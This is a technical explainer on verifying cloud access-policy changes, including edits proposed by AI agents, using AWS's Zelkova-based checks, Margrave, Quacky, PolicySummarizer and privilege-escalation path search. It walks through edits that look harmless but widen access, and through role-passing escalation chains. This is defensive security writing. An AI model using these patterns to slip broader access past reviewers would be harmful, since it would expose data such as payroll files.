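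The response doesn't include a counterexample. Backes and colleagues listed counterexamples as future work in 2018, and the current interface still has no field for them. For Acme's broad repair, the response would point to statement 0, the only statement in the policy. The agent could see where the problem is but not that payroll is exposed. If several statements cause a failure, the response identifies only one, so the caller has to fix it and run the check again.

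CheckAccessNotGranted doesn't compare a policy with an older version, so it also catches access that a role has had for years. Acme could list the action s3:GetObject and the resource `arn:aws:s3:::acme-data/payroll/*`, and the check would fail any policy that might allow that action on any payroll file. According to AWS's *CheckAccessNotGranted*, if the caller lists only actions, the check covers them on every resource, and if only resources, it covers every action on them.

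In an example from AWS's introductory post, the forbidden list contained `dynamodb:DeleteTable`, which deletes a database table, and the proposed policy contained `dynamodb:Delete*`. The policy failed the check because the wildcard covers the forbidden action. A text search for `dynamodb:DeleteTable` would have missed it.

The list can hold up to 100 actions and 100 resources. According to AWS's *Access*, a wildcard can appear only in the last part of a resource's full name, which identifies the particular resource. The list can't include conditions, so a rule such as "payroll files only from the office network" needs a reference policy and the first check.

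AWS's *CheckNoPublicAccess* lists the 26 resource types that the third check supports, including buckets, message queues, encryption keys and role trust policies. The check returns an error for any other type. It does not help with report-job's own policy, because that is an identity policy, but Acme could run it on any change to the bucket's policy.

AWS charges about £0.002 a call for each of the three checks on the price list for its European Sovereign Cloud, and C1, a company that sells access-management software, gives a price of $0.002. Running three checks on each of 50 change requests from an agent would cost Acme about 30 pence. Engineers can run the first check while editing a policy in AWS's web console, which compares the edit with the existing version. The other two are available only through the command line or the programming interface.

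The more serious limit is that the checks use only the documents they receive. They can't look up whether an account belongs to a particular organisation, for example, so AWS warns that they can't compare access based on the values of aws:PrincipalOrgId and aws:PrincipalAccount, the condition keys that identify the organisation and account a request comes from. If an agent replaces one organisation's ID with another's in a bucket policy, a person still has to review the change.

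### Edits that look harmless

The comparison is most useful when the text of an edit suggests the wrong thing about its effect. The deletion of a deny statement is the simplest example. Suppose an analyst's role at Acme may read everything in acme-data, except that a deny statement covers payroll/. An agent tidying the policy deletes the deny because it hasn't blocked anything for months. If A stands for the requests that the allow statement matches and D for those that the deny matches, then:

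```
New AND NOT Old  =  A AND NOT (A AND NOT D)  =  A AND D
```

The change grants access to whatever both statements match, which here is every payroll file. A reviewer sees only deleted lines, and in most code, deleting lines makes a program do less.

The check can wrongly pass the deletion of a deny statement because it reads only the role's policy. Suppose report-job's policy allows `reports/*` and denies `payroll/*`. No allow statement in that policy covers payroll, so A AND D has no solution and the deny appears redundant. But if the bucket's own policy lets report-job read the whole bucket, deleting the deny lets it read payroll too.

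Acme can close this gap with a second run. Before the comparison, it adds a statement that allows everything to both versions of the policy. A is then true of every request, and the formula becomes:

```
New AND NOT Old  =  (NOT NewDeny) AND OldDeny
```

This finds every request that the policy used to deny explicitly and no longer does, whatever the other policies allow.

Conditions cause similar mistakes. AWS's introductory post compares two policies for starting and stopping virtual machines. The old one applies only if the machine's Owner tag matches the user's name, and the new one omits that condition. The new policy is shorter and easier to read, but it lets a user named bob stop a machine that belongs to alice, so it fails the check.

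An agent could make a subtler change by replacing StringEquals with StringEqualsIfExists in the old policy. It might have a good reason, for instance if somebody forgot to tag a machine that bob needs to restart. The rest of the statement stays the same, so only the condition matters:

```
Old:  tagExists AND tag = username
New:  (NOT tagExists) OR tag = username

New AND NOT Old:  NOT tagExists
```

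The eight added letters let bob start and stop every untagged machine that the statement covers, not just the one he needs.

NotAction lists exceptions, so it reverses the usual meaning of an addition. Suppose a maintenance role has an allow statement whose NotAction list contains iam:* and s3:DeleteObject. A clean-up job fails because the role can't delete files, so the agent removes s3:DeleteObject from the list. The reviewer sees a line containing the word "Delete" disappear, and the role can now delete files. In a deny statement the directions are reversed again:

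| Statement | Adding an action to its list | Removing an action from its list |
|---|---|---|
| Allow with Action | Can open access | Can close access |
| Allow with NotAction | Can close access | Can open access |
| Deny with Action | Can close access | Can open access |
| Deny with NotAction | Can open access | Can close access |

A careful reviewer can tell whether an edit to a single statement adds or removes access. When several statements overlap, the reviewer must also check whether another statement already allows or denies the same action, which the solver does automatically. An allow statement with NotAction also covers actions that AWS introduces later, so the role's access can grow without any change to the policy, and no check on edits can catch this.

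### What a chain of edits can add

The order between policies is transitive. If a second version allows nothing that the first refused, and a third allows nothing that the second refused, then the third allows nothing that the first refused. The same holds for any number of steps, so an agent could make a thousand unsupervised edits to a policy, and if each one passed the check against the version before it, the last version would grant no more access than the original. Acme doesn't need to keep the intermediate versions or check the whole sequence again.

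That guarantee ends as soon as somebody approves a change that fails the check. Suppose Acme compares each proposal with the current version and sends failures to a person. In January the person approves eu.csv for report-job, in March the rest of regional/, in May the archive and in July a folder of contractors' invoices. Each approval seems reasonable, but the approved version becomes the baseline for the next comparison, so each report shows only the newest addition. Access can grow this way until report-job can read the whole bucket, although nobody approved that as a single change.

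Emergencies make the drift worse. If a person approves `acme-data/*` for one night to get a report out, the broad policy is still the baseline the next morning. The agent can then rewrite it in any way that stays within the bucket, and every rewrite will pass as granting no new access.

If every version of the policy has to pass a check against the same fixed ceiling, no sequence of approvals can take the policy above it. People will want to raise the ceiling, and they should treat that as a permission change too. Acme can use the same check to compare the new ceiling with the old one, and it should not let the agent requesting more access edit the ceiling.

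Access can still grow gradually while staying below the ceiling. To measure that growth, Acme can keep a dated copy of each policy and compare the current version with an earlier one, such as last January's. The comparison shows the combined effect of all the additions still in force, including those that people approved one at a time.

### Access that a change takes away

A change can also cause harm by removing access. Suppose the agent repairs the nightly job by replacing `acme-data/reports/*` with `acme-data/regional/*`, when it should have added a second line. The new policy is within Acme's ceiling, so it passes the check. That night the job can read the European figures but none of its other files.

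The reverse check, Old ⇒ New, catches this. The solver looks for a request that satisfies Old AND NOT New, meaning one that used to succeed but no longer would, and finds a request for a file in reports/. AWS doesn't offer this as a separate check, but anyone can run it by giving CheckNoNewAccess the new policy as the existing one and the old policy as the new one.

The two checks together have four possible results, and any answer Zelkova reaches about two policies is one of them. If both checks pass, the policies are equivalent, which is what Acme would want from an agent asked only to tidy up. If only the forward check passes, the change removes access, and if only the reverse check passes, it adds access. If both fail, the policies are incomparable because each allows something the other denies, as happens when the agent replaces reports/ with regional/.

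Strictly applied, the reverse check would reject every deliberate tightening, just as the forward check rejects every useful grant. The remedy is also similar. Backes and colleagues note that a reference policy can serve as a lower bound as well as an upper one. Acme could write such a lower bound, or floor, containing only the requests that must keep working:

```
Floor ⇒ New    and    New ⇒ Ceiling
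```

For report-job, the floor would be `reports/*` and `regional/eu.csv`. A company would also want a floor for the administrators who repair its systems, so that an agent that adds a broad deny statement can't lock out the people who would have to undo it. Amazon GuardDuty, a threat detection service, already uses Zelkova to check a floor. When a customer signs up, Zelkova confirms that the customer's policy grants the permissions GuardDuty needs.

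A floor check on one policy does not prove that a request will be allowed, because a deny statement in another policy could still block it.

### Replaying past requests

Google Cloud's Policy Simulator checks for lost access differently, by testing a proposed policy against real past requests. According to *Policy Simulator for allow policies*, it retrieves the access attempts of the last 90 days, evaluates each one under the current policies and again with the proposed change, and reports those whose results differ. The evaluation under the current policies is necessary because they may have changed since the original attempt, and the effects of those changes should not be attributed to the new proposal.

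For removals, replay is often more informative than a proof. The reverse check fails whether the lost access is to a folder that nobody has opened in years or one that a program reads every hour. Replay identifies the access that people and programs have used recently. It also accounts for policies that a resource inherits from the folder or organisation above it, unlike AWS's comparison of two documents. But it will miss a job that runs once a year.

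Replay is a poor test for new access because it only tests attempts that are already in the logs. Suppose Acme kept its files with Google and the simulator covered reads of individual files. Report-job has tried to read eu.csv and failed, so a replay of the broad repair would list that file as access gained, which is what Acme wanted. The repair would also give report-job access to the payroll files, which Acme did not want, but the replay would not list them because report-job has never tried to read them.

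The simulator would not get that far, because it supports storage buckets but not the files inside them. The sample output in Google Cloud's *Test role changes with Policy Simulator* marks the permission to read a file as unsupported. The simulator also can't evaluate grants with conditions, and reports the result as unknown. For deny policies, which Google keeps separate from the policies that grant access, Google Cloud reports only access that a change would revoke, so deleting a deny rule would never show up as access gained.

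Google's overview also states that the simulation fails if there are more than 5,000 log entries. Google Cloud's *gcloud iam simulator replay-recent-access*, updated in May 2026, describes the command-line version as replaying only the most recent 1,000. A busy project could produce either number in minutes, so a large company may get no simulation or one that covers much less than 90 days.

### Margrave and the full list of differences

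People were comparing policies logically before AWS built its tools. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) presented Margrave, a program for policies written in XACML. The paper opens with an example in which a company finds sensitive information on a public web page. An administrator quickly edits the policy and the information disappears from the page, but nobody knows what else the edit changed.

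Margrave could check a policy against a stated rule, and could also compare two versions of a policy without one. Fisler and colleagues called this comparison change-impact analysis. They expected companies would rarely write down everything that mattered, but thought people could still spot a mistake if they saw all its effects.

The Margrave paper's example is a university's policy on grades. Faculty may assign and view both internal and external grades, and students may receive external ones. The university then adds teaching assistants, and the policy's author mistakenly gives them the same rights as faculty. Margrave compares the two versions and lists eight kinds of request that now succeed, one for each combination of action (assigning or viewing), kind of grade, and whether the teaching assistant is also a student. Four of the eight involve external grades, which assistants were not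 supposed to assign or view. After the author corrects the policy, the list contains only requests involving internal grades.

Margrave produces the list by turning each policy into a decision diagram, a branching series of yes-or-no questions about a request, such as whether the person is a student or whether the action is "assign". Each path ends in a decision, usually "permit", "deny" or "not applicable" (no rule covers the request). Margrave follows the two diagrams together, taking the questions in the same order, and labels the end of each path with both decisions. A path that ends in "not applicable" under the old policy and "permit" under the new one represents new access.

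The comparison was fast even on 2005 computers. Fisler and colleagues tried it on the policy of Continue, a working system for managing academic conferences. The policy needed 50 yes-or-no variables. Margrave took about two seconds to read it and build its diagram, and two milliseconds to compute the difference between two versions.

Margrave also treated new permissions and new refusals equally. Fisler and colleagues accepted that changing a refusal to a permission is often the dangerous kind of change, but pointed out that an unexpected refusal deserves just as much attention when an edit is meant to publish something.

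Margrave could list every difference because its policies named a limited number of roles, actions and kinds of resource. An IAM pattern such as `acme-data/*` matches file names of any form, so a list of the individual requests it adds would be far too long to read.

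## Describing and measuring the access that a change adds

When a change fails the comparison with the old policy, the solver has found one request that the change would newly allow. Whoever approves the change also needs to know what other access it grants and to whom, and an agent needs the same information to draft a narrower change. Researchers have tried grouping the newly allowed requests under short descriptions and counting them.

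### Who gains access

Access Analyzer has grouped requests since its launch in December 2019. Its engine uses stratified predicate abstraction, which Backes, Berrueco and colleagues describe in *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*. The method determines who has access rather than whether a policy is correct, so a tool can use it before anyone has written a rule to check.

Their example is a policy whose conditions test the network a request comes from and the organisation that sent it. Simplified, it reads:

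```
Allow  if network = a or network = b
Allow  if organisation = 2
Deny   if network = b and organisation ≠ 1
```

A predicate is a test on a request, such as "the network is a". The method takes its predicates from the values that appear in the policy, here two networks and two organisations. The policy treats all other networks alike because no statement mentions them, so a single predicate, "some other network", can stand for them all. The same goes for organisations. This divides every possible request into nine groups:

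| | Organisation 1 | Organisation 2 | Any other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network a | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Network b | Allowed | Denied | Denied |
| Any other | Denied | Allowed | Denied |

A tool could query Zelkova about each group and report the five that the policy allows. The list would be accurate but longer than necessary, since the organisation makes no difference on network a. Checking every group would also be slow for larger policies, because ten keys with three groups each give 59,049 combinations.

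The stratified method starts with the broadest description. For each description, it uses Zelkova to check whether the policy allows a request that fits that description but none of the narrower ones beneath it. If so, the description becomes a finding; otherwise, the method splits it into narrower descriptions.

| Description | Request that would justify it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Other network, other organisation | Denied, so split |
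| Network a | Network a, other organisation | Allowed, so a finding |
| Network b | Network b, other organisation | Denied, so split |
| Organisation 1 | Other network, organisation 1 | Denied, so split |
| Organisation 2 | Other network, organisation 2 | Allowed, so a finding |
| Network b and organisation 1 | The same | Allowed, so a finding |

After six questions, the method has produced three findings: network a has access, organisation 2 has access, and organisation 1 has access from network b. It skips the question about organisation 2 on network b because an existing finding covers that case. None of the findings contains a "not" or an "except", so a reader doesn't have to work out how the deny statement interacts with the other statements.

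The finding about organisation 2 is slightly too broad, because the policy refuses that organisation on network b. Backes, Berrueco and colleagues accept this imprecision. Every request that the policy allows falls under some finding, so a reviewer who approves of all the findings can approve the policy.

For permission changes, though, the extra breadth can hide new access. If an agent relaxes the deny statement to exempt organisation 2 as well as organisation 1, organisation 2 can now get in from network b. The method still returns the same three findings, so comparing the lists from before and after would show no change. The method would reveal the new access if it ran on the formula New AND NOT Old instead of on each policy separately. It would then return a single finding, organisation 2 from network b. The algorithm would allow this, but Access Analyzer, as the paper describes it, summarises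 whole policies and runs again when a policy changes.

To evaluate the method, the AWS team took 1,387 customer policies in use and excluded those with fewer than ten possible findings. Only 165 remained, so most of them were simple by this measure. The method returned at most half of the possible findings for 85% of the 165 policies, and at most a fifth for 64%. It had to examine every possible description for only 15% of the 165. Each finding took less than 430 milliseconds, except in one policy, where it took about 2.3 seconds. Even a fifth of the possible findings can be a long list when a policy has many, and the team did not test whether the findings helped people make better decisions.

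The findings also use only values that appear in a policy. For Acme's broad repair, the method would report new access to files beginning with acme-data/. It would not mention payroll, because neither version of the policy does.

### Counting the requests

*Quantifying Permissiveness of Access Control Policies* (Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues, 2022) defines a policy's permissiveness as the number of requests it allows. The paper's tool, Quacky, translates a policy into a formula much as Zelkova does, then uses a model counter, which counts the formula's solutions instead of finding just one.

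Suppose that every file name has four letters, each either a or b. The pattern `*` matches all 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 names. The pattern `a*` fixes the first letter and matches 8. Changing `a*` to `*` therefore adds the 8 names that begin with b.

Quacky counts the names without listing them. Its model counter builds an automaton that accepts exactly the matching strings, then counts the paths that end in an accepting state. In the toy case, each additional letter doubles the number of paths, so the count for four letters can be calculated directly from the count for three. Real names can be any length, so Quacky needs an upper limit, usually 100 characters. It allows 256 possibilities for each character.

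The alternative is to have an ordinary solver list the requests one at a time. Eiers and colleagues tried this with Z3, on a test policy that allowed two actions on a resource called bar and on any resource beginning with foo. When at most one character could follow foo, the policy allowed 516 requests, and Z3 took 17 seconds to list them. With up to two characters, it allowed about 130,000, and Z3 had found 3,446 when it reached the 20-minute time limit. Quacky counted them all in under a second.

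A count is most informative when someone knows what it should be. In one case from an AWS forum, a user wanted to open a bucket to only a few named identities. The suggested policy contained a wildcard, and Quacky counted 84 billion possible user IDs of up to 20 characters that it would admit, compared with 2 when the wildcard was removed.

### Why a count does not measure harm

The best real example in the Quacky paper shows both the appeal and the weakness of counting. In December 2021, AWS extended the policy that its automated support systems use and accidentally added s3:GetObject, the action that reads files. A bot published the change on GitHub, several users objected, and AWS removed the action.

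| Version | Actions | Requests allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 24 | 4.09 × 10<sup>138</sup> |
| With the mistake | 47 | 2.22 × 10<sup>205</sup> |
| After the fix | 46 | 1.78 × 10<sup>205</sup> |

Eiers and colleagues point out that removing s3:GetObject lowers the count noticeably, while removing s3:DescribeJob instead would leave it at 2.22 × 10<sup>205</sup>. They describe the effect of s3:GetObject as almost an order of magnitude, but by their own figures it raised the count by only a quarter. The additions that AWS kept multiplied the count by more than 10<sup>66</sup>. Anyone who reviewed the new actions in order of their effect on the count, largest first, would have reached s3:GetObject, the one that alarmed people, long after the others.

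The length of a folder's name can distort the count just as badly. `acme-data/tmp/*` matches about four billion times as many names as `acme-data/payroll/*`, even if each folder holds thirty files, because "tmp" is four characters shorter and leaves more room for file names within the length limit. Quacky counts names that could exist, although a company that knows its real file names can add them as a constraint. Even then, a salary list and a lunch menu count as one file each, because the policy contains no information about the value of what a change exposes.

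Counting is also slow for some services. Eiers and colleagues collected 41 policies from 30 forum posts about three AWS services, and added five role definitions from Microsoft's Azure documentation. They made 546 variants of 29 of the AWS policies, imitating careless edits by removing conditions, replacing lists with wildcards and turning deny statements into broad allow statements. Counting took an average of 0.8 seconds for a storage policy and 10 seconds for a virtual-machine policy. Virtual-machine policies had taken 129 seconds before the team found a more compact way to encode the list of valid actions.

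Most, but not all, of the careless edits opened access. In a later comparison of 546 originals with their variants, 302 variants were more permissive than the original, 48 were less permissive, 126 were equivalent, and 44 were incomparable. The remaining 26 comparisons timed out.

### Counting addresses to decide what is public

AWS does count network addresses in production. Its Block Public Access check treats a policy as private if it grants access only to a limited set of trusted values, such as particular accounts. The original check relied on the fact that any list of named accounts is tiny compared with the trillion possible account numbers. This isn't true of lists of IPv4 addresses, because there are only about 4.3 billion of them. A company may own a /8 range, which has 16,777,216 addresses, and a policy that listed all 256 such ranges would admit the entire internet without using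 a wildcard.

AWS therefore had to decide how many addresses a policy could accept requests from before it counted as public. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) explains that AWS chose the size of one /8 range after talking to customers. A policy is public if it accepts requests from more addresses than that, not counting statements already limited to something trusted.

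Standard SMT solvers can't count solutions, and the check has to finish within three seconds. The AWS method avoids counting individual addresses by dividing them into classes that the policy treats identically. In the paper's example, one statement lets a user called Alice in from 14.0.0.0/7, another lets Bob in from 20.0.0.0/7, and a third denies everything from 14.0.0.0/8. User names don't count as trusted, because AWS doesn't assign them. The three statements create these classes:

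| Class | Addresses | Does the policy allow any request from it? |
|---|---|---|
| 14.0.0.0/8 | 16,777,216 | No |
| 15.0.0.0/8 | 16,777,216 | Yes, from Alice |
| 20.0.0.0/7 | 33,554,432 | Yes, from Bob |

One address from each class is enough to determine the last column. The sizes of the allowed classes add up to 50,331,648, which is over the limit, so the policy is public. The method puts the tests and the addition into one formula, so the solver needs to run only once. For NFA2SAT, which can't do arithmetic, a second version works out in advance which combinations of classes would exceed the limit. In this example, Bob's range alone would exceed it, and so would the two smaller ranges together.

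On 700,000 policies that mention addresses, the version with arithmetic timed out on 13 and the other on 7. Both took 8 milliseconds on average. D'Antoni and colleagues had rejected Quacky's approach as too slow, citing an average of more than 100 seconds for simple virtual-machine policies. That matches Quacky's time without its compact encoding, but the 10 seconds it takes with the encoding would still have been too long. Quacky's model counter also couldn't handle the bit vectors that Zelkova uses for addresses.

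Any fixed limit gives odd results for policies close to it. An agent could replace a single office address with the /8 range around it, which contains 16,777,216 addresses, and the policy would still not count as public. If the range belongs to an internet provider, most of those addresses belong to strangers. The limit suits a default that has to work for millions of customers without their input. For a permission change, Acme could apply the same method to New AND NOT Old with a much lower limit, and send any change that adds more than, say, 256 addresses to a person.

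### Repairing a policy until it fits a limit

*Quantitative Policy Repair for Access Control on the Cloud* (Eiers, Sankaran and Bultan, 2023) uses the count as a target. Its program takes an overly broad policy, a limit on its permissiveness and a list of requests that must keep working. It finds the statement that allows the most requests and deletes that statement's most permissive combination of action and resource. It then checks which required requests have stopped working, writes a new pattern that covers them, and repeats until the policy is within the limit.

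In one example, a role that collects log files may read everything in a bucket called backend. The required requests include reads of eight log files, such as `backend/user44012/status.log` and `backend/admin3/status.log`. The program replaces `backend/*` with two patterns, `backend/user?????/status.log` and `backend/admin*/status.log`. Unlike a list of the eight files, these patterns also cover other logs.

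The program expresses limits as a number of unknown characters. At 30, the tightest limit tested, it used patterns to repair 29 of 43 policies from forum posts. For the other 14, it listed the required requests one by one instead. At a limit of 80, it repaired all 43 with patterns. All the repairs met the limit, but 30 unknown characters still allow about 10<sup>72</sup> requests. The required requests were also synthetic, because the forum posts didn't include any.

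The limit controls how many requests remain allowed, but not which ones. Suppose Acme had already applied the broad repair and then used the program to tighten it, requiring that requests for a few files in `reports/` and for `regional/eu.csv` stay allowed. At its coarsest setting, the program could merge those paths into `acme-data/re*`. That pattern excludes payroll but would include a folder called `redundancies/`. A repaired policy therefore needs the same check against a ceiling as any other proposal.

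Other papers repair policies without a numerical target. *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues) starts from an IAM policy and synthesises a more restrictive one. *CloudFix* (Hall, Ungaro and Eiers, 2025) uses a language model to propose the repair and an SMT solver to verify it, partly because purely symbolic methods have not transferred well to cloud policies.

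### Having a language model write the description

A language model can explain a policy in plain English, but the explanation may be wrong. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026) gave models a policy and 20 requests, half of which the policy allowed. The reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, predicted 59% to 68% of the outcomes correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Even so, their explanations were fluent and consistent. Newer models may well do better, but a reviewer still couldn't tell a correct explanation from a wrong one by reading it.

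Vatsa and colleagues therefore built a tool, PolicySummarizer, that uses the model only to shorten an exact description. The tool turns the policy into an automaton and extracts a regular expression for the resources the policy allows. In one example, a musician denies access to everything in a bucket except certain songs and lyrics. The exact expression is more than 4,000 characters long. The model shortened it to two patterns, one for songs and one for lyrics, and the tool confirmed that the short version matched the same names.

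To check this, the tool counts the names that both expressions match and divides by the number that at least one matches. In the toy case with four-letter names, describing `a*` as `*` would score 8/16, or 0.5. If the score falls below the user's threshold, the tool discards the model's version and returns the exact one.

The threshold should be 1, because a description can score about 0.99 and still miss almost all real file names. The tool counts names of up to 100 characters, drawn from 95 printable characters, so nearly all the names that a wildcard matches are exactly 100 characters long. Almost all real file names are shorter, and a description that missed every shorter name would lose only about 0.01 from its score. Vatsa and colleagues recommend a threshold of 1 for high-assurance reviews.

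The model, Claude Sonnet 4, had five attempts at each description, and the tool kept the best. It described 497 of 546 AWS policies exactly, while 27 descriptions had little or no overlap with the actual policy. It did slightly worse at describing the access that an edit adds, which is what a reviewer of permission changes needs. Of 340 such descriptions, 298 were exact and 25 had no overlap with the access actually added. With the threshold at 1, these failures make the result harder to read but no less accurate, because the reviewer gets the long expression instead.

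The exact expression was a much better starting point than counterexamples. When Vatsa and colleagues gave the model 1,000 requests from Z3 and asked it to generalise, its descriptions scored 0.32 on average, compared with 0.89 when it was given 1,000 names drawn from the exact expression. An agent that collects counterexamples from a solver and guesses the pattern behind them could easily misjudge what access its change adds.

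In a user study, 41 software engineers and graduate students compared two policies that looked different but allowed the same requests. Only 18 saw that nothing had been added when they had only the policies to read, compared with 39 when they used PolicySummarizer. Everyone used the tool second, on policies they had already seen, so some of the gain may come from practice. Vatsa and colleagues acknowledge that a simple equivalence check would also have answered the question. The result is therefore stronger evidence of how badly people read policies than of how well they judge a description of real new access.

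PolicySummarizer describes only resources. If an agent changed the action in report-job's policy from `s3:GetObject` to `s3:*`, the tool would correctly report new access to the files in reports/, but a reviewer would not learn that the job can now delete them. The automaton also contains the action and the principal, so the method could be extended to describe them.

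## From one policy document to everything a principal can reach

The policy attached to report-job is only one of the policies that determine what the job can do. Others apply to the bucket, the account and Acme's whole organisation, and each can widen or narrow the job's access. A principal's effective access is what it can do after AWS combines all these policies.

Suppose report-job's own policy allows it to read everything in acme-data, but Acme has also given the role a permissions boundary, a second policy that limits what the role may do. The boundary allows only `reports/*`, so the job can't read the payroll files. An agent then detaches the boundary to clear an error. Neither document has changed, so comparing old and new versions shows no difference, but the job can now read the payroll files. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* warns that removing a boundary might increase what a user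 can do.

### How AWS combines its policies

Six kinds of policy can affect a request:

| Policy | Attached to | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Identity policy | A user, group or role | Grants access |
| Resource policy | A resource, such as a bucket | Grants access |
| Permissions boundary | A user or role | Limits what the user or role can do |
| Session policy | One session, a period in which a program uses a role | Limits that session |
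| Service control policy (SCP) | An organisation or part of it | Limits what its principals can do |
| Resource control policy (RCP) | An organisation or part of it | Limits access to its resources |

For a request within one account, the evaluation steps that AWS (2025) lists come to this formula:

```
allowed = NOT AnyDeny
      AND SCP AND RCP
      AND (Direct OR ((Identity OR ViaRole) AND Boundary AND Session))
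```

AnyDeny is true if any of the six policies has a deny statement that matches the request. Each of the other terms is true if its policy allows the request, and a limit that Acme hasn't set counts as true. The resource policy appears twice: ViaRole means it allows the role, and Direct means it names the particular user or session making the request.

Direct grants skip the boundary and the session policy, so an edit that seems to narrow access can widen it. Suppose the bucket's policy lets the role report-job read all of acme-data, while the role's boundary allows only `reports/*`. An agent changes the bucket's policy to name a single session, report-job/nightly, instead of the role. That session can now read payroll because the boundary no longer applies to it, even though the new line covers one session and the old one covered them all.

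A bucket policy can also identify a role by allowing every principal and adding a condition that matches the role's name. Boundaries and session policies don't limit this kind of grant either, so two statements that name the same role can give it different access.

Some cases need a different formula. An identity policy alone can't grant access to an encryption key or let a principal assume a role, because the key's policy or the role's trust policy must also allow it. According to AWS, SCPs don't apply to principals in the organisation's management account or to service-linked roles. AWS also exempts an account's root user from the default refusal.

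The formula shows when a check on one document is enough. If an agent edits only report-job's identity policy, and the edit neither adds an allowed request nor removes a denied one, then the job's effective access can't grow, whatever the other policies contain. A ceiling guarantees less, because it limits only what one document contributes. Acme may have a ceiling that keeps payroll out of report-job's policy, and another that keeps outsiders out of the bucket's policy. An agent could still give report-job access to payroll through the bucket's policy without violating either ceiling.

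### A bucket that trusts a whole account

Access between accounts follows a stricter rule, because both accounts' policies must allow it. Barnett and colleagues use an example of such access to show why a tool can't analyse each policy separately and then combine the answers.

A role called Ace belongs to account 111, and a bucket called Photo belongs to account 222. The bucket's policy allows account 111 to read files but doesn't mention Ace. Ace has no policy of its own, so AWS refuses its requests. Now suppose an agent adds a statement that lets Ace read the bucket. The two policies become:

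```
Ace's policy:     p = "111/Ace" AND a = "s3:GetObject"
                  AND r begins with "Photo/"
Bucket's policy:  p = "111" AND a = "s3:GetObject"
```

A tool that looked for a request satisfying both formulas would find none, since p can't be both "111/Ace" and "111". It would conclude that the edit has no effect. In fact AWS now lets Ace read the bucket. By trusting account 111, the bucket's owner left it to that account's administrators to decide which of their users and roles get in. AWS therefore evaluates the bucket's policy twice, once for Ace and once for the account:

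```
allowed = NOT AnyDeny AND Identity
      AND (the bucket's policy allows Ace OR it allows account 111)
```

The bucket's policy didn't change, so a check triggered by edits in account 222 would not have run. In account 111, the effect of the new line depends on a document that another company may own.

IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, which Barnett and colleagues tested against the live engine, models this delegation by substituting the right principal each time it evaluates a policy. One team at Amazon uses it to find every principal that can reach highly sensitive data, such as payment and health records. The team previously used its own code on top of Zelkova to combine policies. The two methods agreed on all 3,819 of the team's requests that were compared, and the new tool took about a tenth of a second longer on average.

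Another Amazon tool uses the analyser to vet changes to the company's SCPs before anyone makes them. It combines the proposed SCPs with principals' identity policies, then checks that the change doesn't open access that should never be allowed (the ceiling) or block access that applications need (the floor). In 2025 the analyser was still an internal service handling about two million requests a week, and AWS was working on versions for customers.

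Customers can use Access Analyzer to examine combined access after a change. Its original findings cover only access by outsiders. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings*, the tool treats any sharing within the chosen account or organisation as safe, so these findings wouldn't show that report-job can read payroll. In June 2025 AWS (2025) added findings about internal access, at first for storage buckets and two kinds of database. The customer selects the resources, and the tool checks them daily against identity and resource policies, boundaries, SCPs and RCPs.

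Acme could select acme-data and learn within about a day that report-job had gained access, but by then the job could have read the payroll files. The service also has size limits. AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* excludes organisations with more than 70,000 users and roles. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer error findings* describes an error that replaces the normal findings when more than 3,000 principals can reach a resource.

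### Using another role's permissions

Effective access covers the requests a principal makes in its own name, but the principal may also be able to act through another role that has more access. Privilege escalation means using permissions one holds to obtain permissions one was not given.

One well-known pattern combines iam:PassRole, the right to hand a role to a service, with the right to run code on that service, for example by creating a function (a small program). The function runs with the permissions of the role it receives. People who deploy software ordinarily have both rights.

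Suppose Acme has a role called deployer with two policies, each managed by a different team with its own ceiling. One ceiling allows deployer to create and run functions. The other allows it to hand any of Acme's service roles to a function. On Monday an agent adds the permission to create functions, and on Tuesday another agent adds the permission to hand over a role called payroll-sync. Both edits pass. Neither mentions acme-data, but together they complete a path:

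```
deployer may create and run a function
AND deployer may hand payroll-sync to it
AND payroll-sync's trust policy accepts the function service
AND payroll-sync may read acme-data/payroll/
```

A check on deployer's effective access would miss this, because AWS would correctly refuse any request by deployer to read payroll. The request that succeeds comes from payroll-sync, which already had that access.

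A single ceiling for both policies wouldn't help, because a ceiling describes allowed requests one at a time. If it allows each of two requests, it also allows a policy that grants both. Acme has to either forbid one of the requests outright, for instance by listing the few roles that deployer may hand over, or look for paths.

### Searching for paths

Tools look for paths by representing an account as a graph. Each role or resource is a point, and an arrow from one to another means that the first can act on the second, such as by taking on its permissions or reading its data. A solver can decide whether each arrow exists, because that depends on policies. A standard graph search can then look for chains of arrows.

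*Cloud Resource Protection via Automated Security Property Reasoning* (Xu, Guo and colleagues) describes a tool of this kind called Security Invariants, which AWS runs on its own services before launch. Zelkova is used to determine which of the arrows that depend on access policies belong in the graph, and a second program searches the graph for forbidden patterns. In one example, role R1 can take on role R2, R2 can take on R3, and R3 can attach policies to R1. R1 can therefore act as R3 and give itself administrator permissions. There could be a good reason for each of the three permissions, and a check on any one role would miss the loop.

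Security Invariants can analyse more than 600 million resources in 24 hours. Engineers marked 7% of its findings as not useful, usually because another safeguard already covered the problem. Only 0.1% of all findings were errors by the tool. Both percentages measure false alarms, and Xu and colleagues do not estimate how many dangerous paths the tool misses.

In a sample of 12 reviews, analysing one launch took between about five minutes, for 1,400 resources, and over 12 hours, for 457,370. A gate would need a faster method. Any path that a change opens must use at least one new arrow, so the gate could keep a current graph and search outwards from the arrows that the change adds, instead of searching the whole graph each time.

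*Grasp* (Polinsky, Datta and colleagues, 2024), a tool for applications built from many small cloud functions, also follows data. It assumes that an attacker may take over any function. In the paper's example, functionA isn't allowed to read a bucket but can reach it through functionB, which is allowed to read it. Zelkova checks functionA's own requests, so it would correctly find that functionA can't read the bucket, while Grasp would correctly find that it can through functionB.

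Grasp links two functions in three ways:

```
A can influence B if
    A may invoke B
 OR A may write to X, and B may read X
 OR A may cause an event that starts B
```

The second and third links matter for permission changes because an edit that lets a function write to a bucket may also let it influence every function that reads from the bucket. Whether that is dangerous depends on the reading functions' code, which the policy doesn't contain. For example, a function that only resizes pictures may do nothing harmful with a malicious file.

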